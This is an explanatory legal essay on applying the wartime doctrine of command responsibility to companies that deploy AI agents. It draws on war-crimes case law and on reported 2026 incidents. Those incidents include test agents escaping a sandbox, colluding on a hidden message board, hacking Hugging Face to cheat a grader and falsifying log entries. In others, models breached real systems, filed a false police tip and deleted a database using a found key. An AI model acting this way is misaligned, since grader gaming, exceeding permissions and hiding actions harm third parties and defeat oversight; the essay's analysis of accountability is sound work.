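# Command responsibility for organizations that deploy AI agents

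## Command responsibility and the organizations that run AI agents

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a rule of international criminal law that makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes, even if the superior did not order or join in them. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Courts shaped the rule after the Second World War, mostly in trials of generals and admirals.

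Some lawyers now ask whether a rule like command responsibility could fit organizations that deploy AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions over many steps with little human involvement. Sometimes an agent does damage that nobody asked for, and the company running it can truthfully say it gave no such instruction. Applying command responsibility to that company is an analogy under discussion, not existing law.

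Critics raise two opposing objections to the idea. Some fear overreach, where people or organizations are held liable without the control, knowledge or fault that would justify it. Others fear an accountability gap, where harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Both objections are older than AI, and the first dates back to the case that founded the doctrine.

### What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

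Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that "plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement". The most useful account for legal purposes is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. The paper came out of meetings IMDA held with more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May 2026, and it identifies the features of an agent that matter for liability. An agent works with few or no humans involved between instruction and outcome. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks and changes course when its first attempt fails. It can also change a file or place an order itself, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person may or may not rely on.

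An AI agent can take actions because its builders connect a language model to tools, mostly ordinary software for querying a database, searching the web or running code. The choice of tools largely determines how much harm the agent can do. IMDA cites one incident in which a coding agent wiped the live database of the company using it, despite safeguards, and another in which an agent began mining cryptocurrency on processors meant for other work.

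Any one agent involves several parties. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. In IMDA's categories, the model developer supplies the language model the agent reasons with. A tooling provider supplies the connection to the payment system, and a platform provider supplies the environment in which a system provider builds the agent. The retailer is the deployer, because it uses the agent for its own business purposes. The clerk who types in a request is an end user, and a stranger whose account the agent debits by mistake is an affected third party.

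These roles are archetypes, as IMDA notes, and one organization can hold several at once. An AI laboratory that uses its own agents for its research is both developer and deployer, and a retailer that builds its own refund agent is both system provider and deployer. The deployer is the natural first candidate for command responsibility because it most resembles an officer who sends troops on a mission, but the developer may have had more influence over how the agent behaves.

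That division of influence is an obstacle. Model developers can shape an agent's capabilities and safety properties but have limited insight into how it will be used. Parties further down the chain know more about its use but have less opportunity to change the model's basic behaviour. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) takes up an argument by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor that accountability is coherent only where one entity has both the knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Armies try to give a commander both, whereas the market for AI agents tends to spread them across several companies.

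### The Yamashita case

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American forces landed there. Over the following months, troops under his command murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners on an enormous scale. He surrendered in September 1945, and within weeks an American military commission of five generals was trying him in Manila. The prosecutors listed 123 crimes by his troops and charged that he had permitted them by disregarding his duty as a commander to control his men. They did not accuse him of ordering any of the crimes. In December the commission sentenced him to death.

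Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him on 4 February 1946 by six votes to two. The majority held that the law of war requires a commander to take the measures that are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. It decided that the commission had jurisdiction and that the charge described a violation of the law of war. It did not weigh the evidence or settle what Yamashita had known, which the commission had also left unclear.

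Justice Frank Murphy dissented on that point. The charge did not allege that Yamashita had taken part in the atrocities, had ordered or condoned them, or had even known of them. Murphy also thought no one had shown that Yamashita could have stopped them. American forces had spent months wrecking his communications and breaking up his units, and now the United States proposed to hang him for the disorder that followed. A week later, in *Application of Homma* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court turned away a similar application from another Japanese general, Masaharu Homma. Murphy dissented again, warning that "tomorrow the precedent here established can be turned against others". The Army executed Yamashita that month.

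The prosecution's answer to Murphy was that crimes so numerous and widespread could have happened only if the general had permitted them or secretly ordered them. That inference is fairly strong when an army's communications are working, but much weaker when headquarters has lost touch with its units. It would be open to the same doubt if a prosecutor drew it about a company from the number of its agents' acts alone.

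Later law kept the commander's duty but put conditions on it. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* traces the line from Yamashita's trial, where liability rested on what a commander had failed to prevent, through the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Article 86(2) of the Protocol, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross guide *Command responsibility and failure to act*, exposes superiors to penalties for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. A charge that alleged neither actual nor constructive knowledge would not satisfy that wording. On this point at least, later law largely adopted the position Murphy had taken in dissent.

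### The three elements

The modern outline of the doctrine comes from a trial about a prison camp. In 1992 Bosnian government forces held Bosnian Serb men and women at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured some of them. The ICTY (1998), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, tried four men for crimes there. The parties disagreed about what the prosecution had to prove. Defence lawyers listed five elements, the last of them that the superior's failure to act had caused the crime. The judges preferred the prosecution's shorter list:

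1. A superior–subordinate relationship existed.
2. The superior knew or had reason to know that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had committed it.
3. The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator.

All of these presuppose that somebody has committed a crime, a precondition the ICTY judges treated as evident. If no subordinate has committed an offence, the superior is not liable under this rule, however careless the supervision. This precondition is a major issue when the "subordinate" is software, though a minor one in a trial about a prison camp, where the guards' acts were plainly crimes.

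The superior–subordinate relationship in the first element depends on effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to *Prosecutor v. Delalic*, a published report of the case, the judges convicted the camp's de facto commander. They acquitted another defendant, who was charged only under command responsibility, because he was not the perpetrators' superior. The rule can therefore fail to reach a person of standing who was close to the events, which its defenders would consider a virtue.

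The third element contains two duties, to prevent crimes and to punish them. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, stresses that breach of either is enough. A superior who learns of a crime only afterwards could not have prevented it but can still be liable for leaving it unpunished. Coco also reports that lawyers still disagree over the defence's old point about causation, which is whether the permanent court's statute requires the superior's failure to have had a causal effect on the crime.

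The ICTY's outline is not limited to soldiers. Its judges relied on the Tokyo trial of Koki Hirota, Japan's foreign minister during the massacre at Nanking. Hirota received reports of the atrocities, raised them with the War Ministry and accepted its assurances that they would stop, but the reports continued for at least a month. The Tokyo judges found him derelict because he had not pressed the cabinet for immediate action and had relied on assurances he knew were not being kept. A manager who forwards a warning to another department and keeps receiving it would be in a similar position, though Hirota's case concerned hundreds of murders.

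### Article 28 of the Rome Statute

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, divides superiors into two classes. Paragraph (a) covers military commanders and people who effectively act as such, and paragraph (b) covers all other superior-subordinate relationships. Anyone who wants to apply the doctrine to organizations that run AI agents has to choose between the two.

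| | Military commanders, Article 28(a) | Other superiors, Article 28(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose crimes | Forces under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control | Subordinates under the superior's effective authority and control |
| Knowledge | "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | "knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
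| Link to the superior's work | No separate condition | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Measures | All necessary and reasonable measures within the commander's power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the competent authorities | The same |

In both classes, the crimes must also have occurred "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The dispute over causation arises from that quoted phrase.

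An executive who supervises people in a civilian business falls under the right-hand column, where the knowledge requirement is very different. If a company's monitoring software logs an agent's repeated attempts to get into other firms' systems and nobody at the company reads the logs, a military standard might well hold the person in charge liable, because he or she should have known. The civilian standard probably would not, because a person can hardly consciously disregard information he or she has never seen. Copying paragraph (a) into commercial law would therefore invite objections that the law goes too far, while copying paragraph (b) would reward companies for not checking what their agents do. The older ICTY formula, "knew or had reason to know", applied to soldiers and civilians alike.

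### Why anyone would borrow a wartime rule for business

The first reason is that nobody can sue or convict the agent itself, because it is neither a human nor a legal person. Some scholars would change that as systems grow more independent. Coco sides with the majority, who oppose the change, because every existing form of criminal liability requires a mental element such as intent or recklessness, and punishment presupposes someone who can suffer it.

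In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on the test. Outside investigators found that around 700 agents took part. A person who did the same would have committed a series of offences. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the conduct was criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach, because convicting a company usually requires a human employee or manager with a guilty mind.

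Nobody ordered the break-in either, which is typical. Yao (2026) observes that an agent's path to harm may be "neither fully chosen by the user nor specifically foreseen by the developer". Rules about ordering or assisting a crime fit such cases badly. Command responsibility holds people answerable for acts they did not order. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, writes in *War Torts* that the doctrine grew from a wish to address guilt for failing to act.

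The working relationship is similar too. A general assigns broad tasks and is absent when soldiers carry them out. *Command Responsibility* (2021), a paper on autonomous weapons, notes that commanders "do not have direct control over each engagement" and bases their responsibility on broader control of operations. It recommends the same standard for human control over weapons, with enough control for responsible command but no requirement that a person direct every movement. A deployer is in a somewhat similar position because it sets the goal, grants the permissions and leaves the steps to the agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that organizations also decide what evidence to keep and which risks to accept, and that liability can make them choose more carefully. It also notes that settling who pays after a failure does not by itself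 stop the agent from taking the harmful step.

Criminologists reach a similar conclusion by assigning duties of prevention to whoever controls the offender, the target or the setting, regardless of that party's intent. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies this approach to AI incidents and gives developers the main duty in most cases. It cautions that a party's capacity to control is only a reason to consider it for a duty and does not prove that a legal duty exists. This caveat deserves more weight than advocates of the analogy usually give it, because command responsibility leads to a criminal conviction, which requires more than proof that someone was in a position to prevent the harm.

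Some existing law already pushes responsibility towards the organization. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A claimant presumably still has to prove whatever else the law requires for liability, and command responsibility is one possible standard for what that should be when the complaint is poor supervision.

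The boldest proposal comes from the law of war. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss Lavender and Gospel, systems that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. They propose that judges treat such systems as "digital subordinates" and count developers, procurement officers and operators, as well as officers in the field, among the possible commanders. Murphy's objection applies to this list with some force, because a procurement officer who signed a contract two years before a strike may have had no control over the system on the day and no information about what it was doing.

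Other writers doubt that the doctrine would hold even the real commander liable. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm is done, and concludes that command responsibility deepens the accountability deficit. Relatedly, Zamani argues that the "should have known" test presupposes a degree of technical foresight that commanders often lack. Both objections concern speed and opacity, so they also apply to commercial agents. They are strongest for a single sudden act, because an agent that misbehaves repeatedly over several days leaves its deployer time to find out.

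### Two mismatches

Anyone drafting a command responsibility rule for AI agents has to deal with two differences between the doctrine and its proposed new use. The first is that courts use command responsibility to convict individuals, whereas the party with the money, the records and the power to switch an agent off is usually an organization. Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over natural persons only, so a company cannot be a defendant there. A borrowed rule would have to name particular officers or redefine "superior" to include corporations, and it is not obvious what it means for a corporation to know something.

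The second difference is the severity of the harm. The court's crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, while most harms caused by commercial agents are far less serious, such as a lost database, a wrong payment or an intrusion into somebody's server. The gravity of atrocities helps to justify convicting a person for an omission, with the stigma and long sentence that follow. Much of that justification is missing for lesser harms, which is a reason to expect a commercial version of the doctrine to carry lighter penalties or to cover only serious harms. Some of these losses would not be crimes even if a human employee had caused them, so the doctrine, which requires an underlying crime, would not apply however poor the supervision was.

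Judges are unlikely to bridge these differences on their own. Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy and resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. Lawyers can argue about whether that prohibition also covers rules of liability such as Article 28. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could adapt the doctrine for war crimes. No such argument is available for a retailer's refund agent, because the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over the company or the loss, so a legislature would have to write the rule. Slabe proposes a new corporate offence modelled on British failure-to-prevent law, under which a company is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions.

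## Establishing what the agent did and who was running it

Before a court can consider whether a company controlled an AI agent, someone has to prove what the agent did and who it was working for. In a war crimes trial, survivors and other soldiers can often testify to that. With AI agents, the evidence is mostly log files, and the company under suspicion usually holds them. Several incidents in 2026 show roughly how much such records can establish.

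### Tests that reached real systems

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began as a test in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The agents should not have been able to contact one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They found that about 1,200 agents came to share an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face came from this group.

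Many of these agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the prescribed way. ExploitGym's makers think this flaw affects 30 to 40% of the set. The agents instead looked for ways to trick the automatic grader, and the investigators think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the grader worked. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend as a product. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier events: agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and an outage that agents caused in early July.

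According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team spotted the anomalous activity, Hugging Face's team stopped it on their side, and the two then made contact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. By then the company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but, as Willison (2026) points out in his chronology, not which model the system used. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure.

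After that admission, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic was at first able to reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

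In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

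Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident to Fortune (2026) and attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also worked on this test. Shepparton News, citing Reuters, quotes Irregular's spokesperson as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", apparently meaning the one in Anthropic's cases. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Meta has not named the victim or disclosed whether the model exposed any data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how bad the harm was.

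### Ordinary tasks that went wrong

Two other incidents are closer to everyday work than hacking exercises are. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved killing, and the model filled it in with a made-up eyewitness account. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and that they then found it in their records as spam that had never reached an investigator.

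Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers similar behaviour on other websites, some run by US government agencies, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. It leaves out the organizations' names, partly at their request. That is reasonable, but it means few people outside Anthropic and the agencies can check the description.

In the other incident, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The loss was obvious without searching any logs. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that it was doing a routine task, used a key it had found in the code, and deleted the backups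 as well. These details are less certain than the deletion itself, because Smith's account is a developer's blog post written months later. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, describes what appears to be the same case and says that the loss also affected the firm's customers but was temporary.

### Who held which role

The parties fit fairly well into IMDA's categories.

| Incident | Developer of the model | Deployer | Others involved | Who was harmed |
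|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular, which built the tests | Three organizations in the first three cases; not public in the fourth |
| UK institute's test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | None known | Not public |
| Meta's intrusion | Meta | Meta | Irregular | One unnamed company |
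| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | None known | Philadelphia police, whose records held a false statement |
| PocketOS deletion | Anthropic | PocketOS | Cursor's maker, as system provider | PocketOS and apparently its customers |

In most rows the developer and the deployer are the same company, which makes these cases easier than the ones courts are likely to see. The PocketOS case is more typical of commercial use because it involved three companies and the main victim was the deployer itself. The companies' roles are also easy to confuse, and Mallett's article describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator when it only supplied the model. Irregular was arguably a deployer because it built the environment in which the agents ran, but Anthropic and Meta are better candidates because the tests served their purposes.

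### Which agent, on whose authority, with which permissions

For legal purposes, it is useful to define an agent as a single run of a model, with its own instructions, tools and record. One model can run as thousands of agents for thousands of customers, so knowing which model was used identifies the developer but not the deployer. In the Hugging Face case, every known attacker belonged to OpenAI, so which of the 700 agents did what hardly matters for OpenAI's position. It would matter a great deal if the agents had belonged to several companies, or if someone had warned OpenAI about a specific agent.

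The next step is to prove authority by tracing the act back to an instruction from a person or organization. OpenAI's instructions permitted only one method of solving each exercise, but agents on the message board also took assignments from other agents. METR's team picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single organizing agent. The agents may have treated these requests as instructions, and one researcher told the team that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents. The last instruction before a harmful act might therefore have come from another agent, with OpenAI's own instruction several links further back in the chain.

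The false police tip raises a different question about authority. Anthropic had told the model to make up its own tasks, so it had authorized the activity, but nobody chose this particular task. According to Novaknown's headline, the instructions also ruled out submitting anything destructive. Whoever wrote the instructions was probably thinking of deleted accounts or cancelled orders, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a lie on a police form counts as destructive.

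Permissions need separate proof because what an organization grants and what its agent can reach are often different. In the tests that Irregular built, the machine had internet access, contrary to the prompt. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew this until the July review. At PocketOS, if Smith is right, nobody had given the agent the key. A claimant would therefore want the machine's actual settings on the day, a list of the credentials issued to the agent, and a list of any others within its reach, rather than relying on the company's written policy.

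### What the logs show

The main record of an agent's conduct is its transcript, which contains the text the model received, the commands it issued, the results that came back and, often, the model's written reasoning. In the incident with the malicious software, the transcript shows Claude Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluding that it was still in a simulation. The victims' server logs could not have contained this reasoning. Written reasoning is generated text and may not match the process that led to the act, so a court should check it against the commands. A court should also check the apology that, according to Mallett, the coding agent produced after wiping the database.

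METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, and even these left gaps:

- They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- Most lacked some of the agent's activity. The team thinks it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
- More than 7% contained false entries, where an agent had made one command look like another. The ones the team found were small experiments and obvious to spot.

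The investigators saw no case of an agent successfully deleting its records, but they could not rule it out. By 19 July agents had gained administrative control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day. A civil claimant has to show that something is more likely than not, and this evidence would be more than enough to show that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. A criminal court would probably accept that too, since OpenAI admits it, but might hesitate to make a finding about what a particular agent did at a particular hour.

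Dates can depend on what counts as the act. The Decoder gives 9 July as the start, when the models began breaking out of the test environment, while METR's team dates the attack on Hugging Face itself from 11 July. Anyone who has to prove that a company knew of an act beforehand must first specify the act in question.

For a victim, getting access to the records is a bigger problem than their quality. Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A victim's share of such evidence can establish what happened on its own servers, but the instructions and permissions are in the deployer's files. Even the investigators OpenAI invited first received only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got the much larger set after pointing out that the first was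 incomplete. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They write that they stand by their findings, but that they made some drafting decisions partly out of concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A court would want to know this before relying on the report as neutral expert evidence.

### Why reconstruction is slow and costly

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one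 of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. However, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

Investigators who don't know where to look may have to search far more records, as Anthropic did. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and missed the January intrusion. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further cases of similar severity, but that result depends heavily on Claude's ability to recognize misconduct by other copies of Claude.

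Explaining why an agent acted as it did takes longer still. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's training to behave as intended. A month later it also cited two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data and, ideally, to run experiments with parts of it removed. A court does not need any of this to decide what an agent did and who was running it. When the harm comes from one agent with a short transcript, as may have happened in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, establishing those facts should take far less work than METR's inquiry.

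### An invented case: the freight company

The following invented case is simple enough to try each legal test on. A freight company buys access to a model and runs 400 agents on it, each doing 50 tasks a day, for a daily total of 20,000. Before deploying the agents, the company tried them on 5,000 test tasks, a quarter of a day's work. Two of those test tasks involved credentials that nobody had given the agent. After deployment, one agent uses a stored credential to cancel another firm's port bookings, and that firm loses $600,000.

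The freight company is the deployer, the seller of the model is the developer, and the firm that lost its bookings is an affected third party. The port's records would probably show a valid login followed by cancellations, which could have come from either an AI agent or a clerk. The freight company's transcripts should show which of the 400 agents logged in, what task it was doing and where it found the credential. The company's access records should show whether anyone had authorized the agent to use that credential. One transcript may be enough here, whereas an investigation on the scale of METR's would cost two-thirds of the loss in computing alone.

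Suppose the freight company kept these records and nobody disputes the facts. Without the records, the other firm could prove its $600,000 loss but very little about who was responsible.

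## Deciding whether an AI agent can count as a subordinate

Suppose the freight company's records prove that its agent cancelled the other firm's bookings. Command responsibility would still apply only if a subordinate had committed a crime. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which the law does not currently recognize in software. A court applying the current doctrine could therefore stop there, without considering control or knowledge.

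Lawyers first debated this problem in the context of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that neither criminal nor civil law guaranteed adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. Some lawyers hoped command responsibility would provide that accountability. The dispute that followed is probably the best guide to how the doctrine would apply to a commercial AI agent.

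### The underlying offence

To convict a commander, prosecutors must prove more than that atrocities happened while he was in command. Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where Serb detainees were beaten, some to death, in 1992 and 1993. In 2006, ICTY trial judges convicted him of failing to prevent some of these crimes and sentenced him to two years in prison. Appeal judges reversed the convictions two years later.

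The ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008) says the appeal judges had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place. But the trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate, Atif Krdžić, the head of the military police. He had not physically committed the crimes, and the trial judges never explained what made him criminally responsible. They also failed to decide whether Orić knew, or had reason to know, of Krdžić's own criminal conduct, which the appeal judges treated as separate from knowledge of the beatings.

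The rule applied in the Orić decision appears in IRMCT's *Subordinate's criminal responsibility*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor. Besides the three usual elements, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate is criminally responsible. Crootof adds in *War Torts* that the offence must be one a prosecutor could charge, even if nobody charges the subordinate. An AI agent cannot meet either version of the test. The Orić decision does not bind the International Criminal Court, let alone a legislature writing a new rule for companies, but anyone who wants to count an agent as a subordinate has to explain why the decision was wrong or should not apply.

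### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the fullest attempt to fit machines into the existing doctrine. They argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with a soldier. Both the soldier and the weapon make their own decisions within a system of command that limits their independence. A commander can give the weapon orders, monitor it, replace it or withdraw it. Buchan and Tsagourias make an exception for a rogue weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command.

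In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) replies that commanders direct, replace and withdraw their other weapons too, and nobody calls those subordinates. Spadaro argues that controlling a tool is different in kind from controlling people. Spadaro examines ten signs of effective control that judges listed in the International Criminal Court's trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, and finds that they largely concern relationships between people. They include the power to promote and discipline members of a force and whether the commander represents its ideology.

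That list supports the argument less than it seems to, because the signs are evidence of control and no commander has to show all of them. Several, such as the power to issue orders and ensure they are followed, fit an AI agent fairly well. Unlike a rifle, it takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the steps. But functioning like a subordinate does not settle an agent's legal status. Spadaro's stronger argument is that the law of war places its obligations on people, so a weapon cannot owe or breach a duty. The same is true of a commercial AI agent under ordinary criminal law.

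A further difficulty is that a superior must punish offenders or refer them to the authorities, and neither is possible with a machine. Spadaro concludes from this that the superior has no effective control over the machine. This goes too far, because effective control means the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a company that can shut an agent down plainly has some ability to prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the Bemba judges defined "repress" with words such as "restrain", which could cover patching a program or taking it out of service. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivation achieves any of the usual aims of punishment. Deactivation surely incapacitates the machine, but it is hard to see how it could deter the machine or give victims retribution.

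The lack of a guilty mind is a harder problem. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers. The more ambitious is that a weapon can have knowledge in the legal sense, because the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness of a circumstance or consequence, and a weapon can sense circumstances and predict consequences. But this equates detecting something with being aware of it, which would mean that a smoke alarm knows about a fire.

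Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to say that a "crime", for this purpose, requires only a wrongful act. Suppose a soldier with a severe mental illness starts killing civilians. The soldier may have a complete excuse, but the commander must still step in, and they think a commander who does nothing is liable. A killing in self-defence is different because the act is lawful, so there is nothing to prevent. They see a machine's attack on civilians as closer to the ill soldier's case.

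Spadaro objects that human subordinates are rarely excused, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. That is true, but it doesn't explain why rarity should matter. If a commander can be liable for ignoring even one blameless killer, the doctrine does not always require a guilty subordinate. A better objection comes from Orić, which requires the subordinate to be criminally responsible. Read literally, that requirement excludes the excused soldier as well as the machine.

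Orić also weakens another of Buchan and Tsagourias's arguments, that commanders need not know exactly who the perpetrators are. The appeal judges accepted that prosecutors might identify subordinates loosely but insisted on proof that culpable subordinates existed. Spadaro therefore has the better case under current law. The example of the ill soldier is a strong argument about what the law should be, because civilians need protection from him as much as from a guilty soldier.

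### Digital subordinates

Coco largely agrees with Spadaro and gives the example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. Most people would assign the general some blame, but Coco finds it unclear whether superior responsibility applies, because the weapon is not a legal person and has no criminal intent. The doctrine still covers human subordinates who misuse AI. If an employee used an agent to steal a rival's data, the employee would be the subordinate and the theft would be the underlying offence.

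The "digital subordinates" proposal from Scharf and Bazzy tries to keep the useful part of the analogy. Commanders traditionally have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. Scharf and Bazzy would apply the first two duties to the AI system. Training would consist of designing the system, testing it and correcting its errors, and commanders would need the means to monitor and halt it. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible.

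This is a sensible description of supervision, and it doesn't pretend to punish software, but it does not establish an underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks intent and tell prosecutors to look for blameworthy people. The ordinary doctrine already applies if prosecutors find one who was the commander's subordinate. If they find nobody, calling the system a subordinate does not meet the requirement in Orić.

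The proposal also fits AI agents less well than it fits its original setting. In the targeting systems that Scharf and Bazzy discuss, a person approves each strike, and their argument relies on those systems not making decisions autonomously. An AI agent may act without anyone's approval, so there may be no operator to discipline.

### The subordinate's crime or the superior's omission

Lawyers disagree about what a superior is guilty of. Some think the superior shares responsibility for the subordinate's crime, so a commander whose troops commit murder is convicted in connection with murder. Others think the superior is guilty of a separate wrong, failing to supervise.

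The ICTY's trial judges set out the omission reading in 2005, in the case of Sefer Halilović, another Bosnian commander. In a passage that Buchan and Tsagourias quote, the judges wrote that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself" but for failing to act, in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' offences. The passage did not decide the case. IWPR, a non-profit news organization, reports in *Command Responsibility Convictions* that the judges acquitted Halilović over the murders of 62 Bosnian Croats because they were not convinced that he had effective control over the troops.

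The Rome Statute supports the opposite reading. Article 28 makes superiors responsible "for" crimes that their forces commit, and Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges take this to mean responsibility for the crimes themselves. Meloni (2007) explains that, on the omission reading, a court convicts the superior of a separate offence instead of a war crime or genocide, and may pass a much lighter sentence. Meloni's example was Orić's two-year term, which the appeal judges later overturned.

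The omission reading is attractive for AI agents because it bases the superior's guilt on the superior's own failure to act, so the agent's lack of a guilty mind matters less. Buchan and Tsagourias rely heavily on this point. Coco thinks the doctrine could expand along these lines into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, including where AI is involved, but warns that this might require significant legal development.

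Coco's caution seems right, because the omission reading does not by itself remove the need for a crime. The Halilović judges wrote that the commander is responsible *because of* the subordinates' crimes, and the judges in the Orić appeal three years later still required a criminally responsible subordinate. The reading does provide a justification for changing the rule. A legislature could fairly make it an offence for a freight company to fail to supervise its agents, but convicting the company of a computer crime that nobody committed would be much harder to defend.

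### Crootof's argument for state liability

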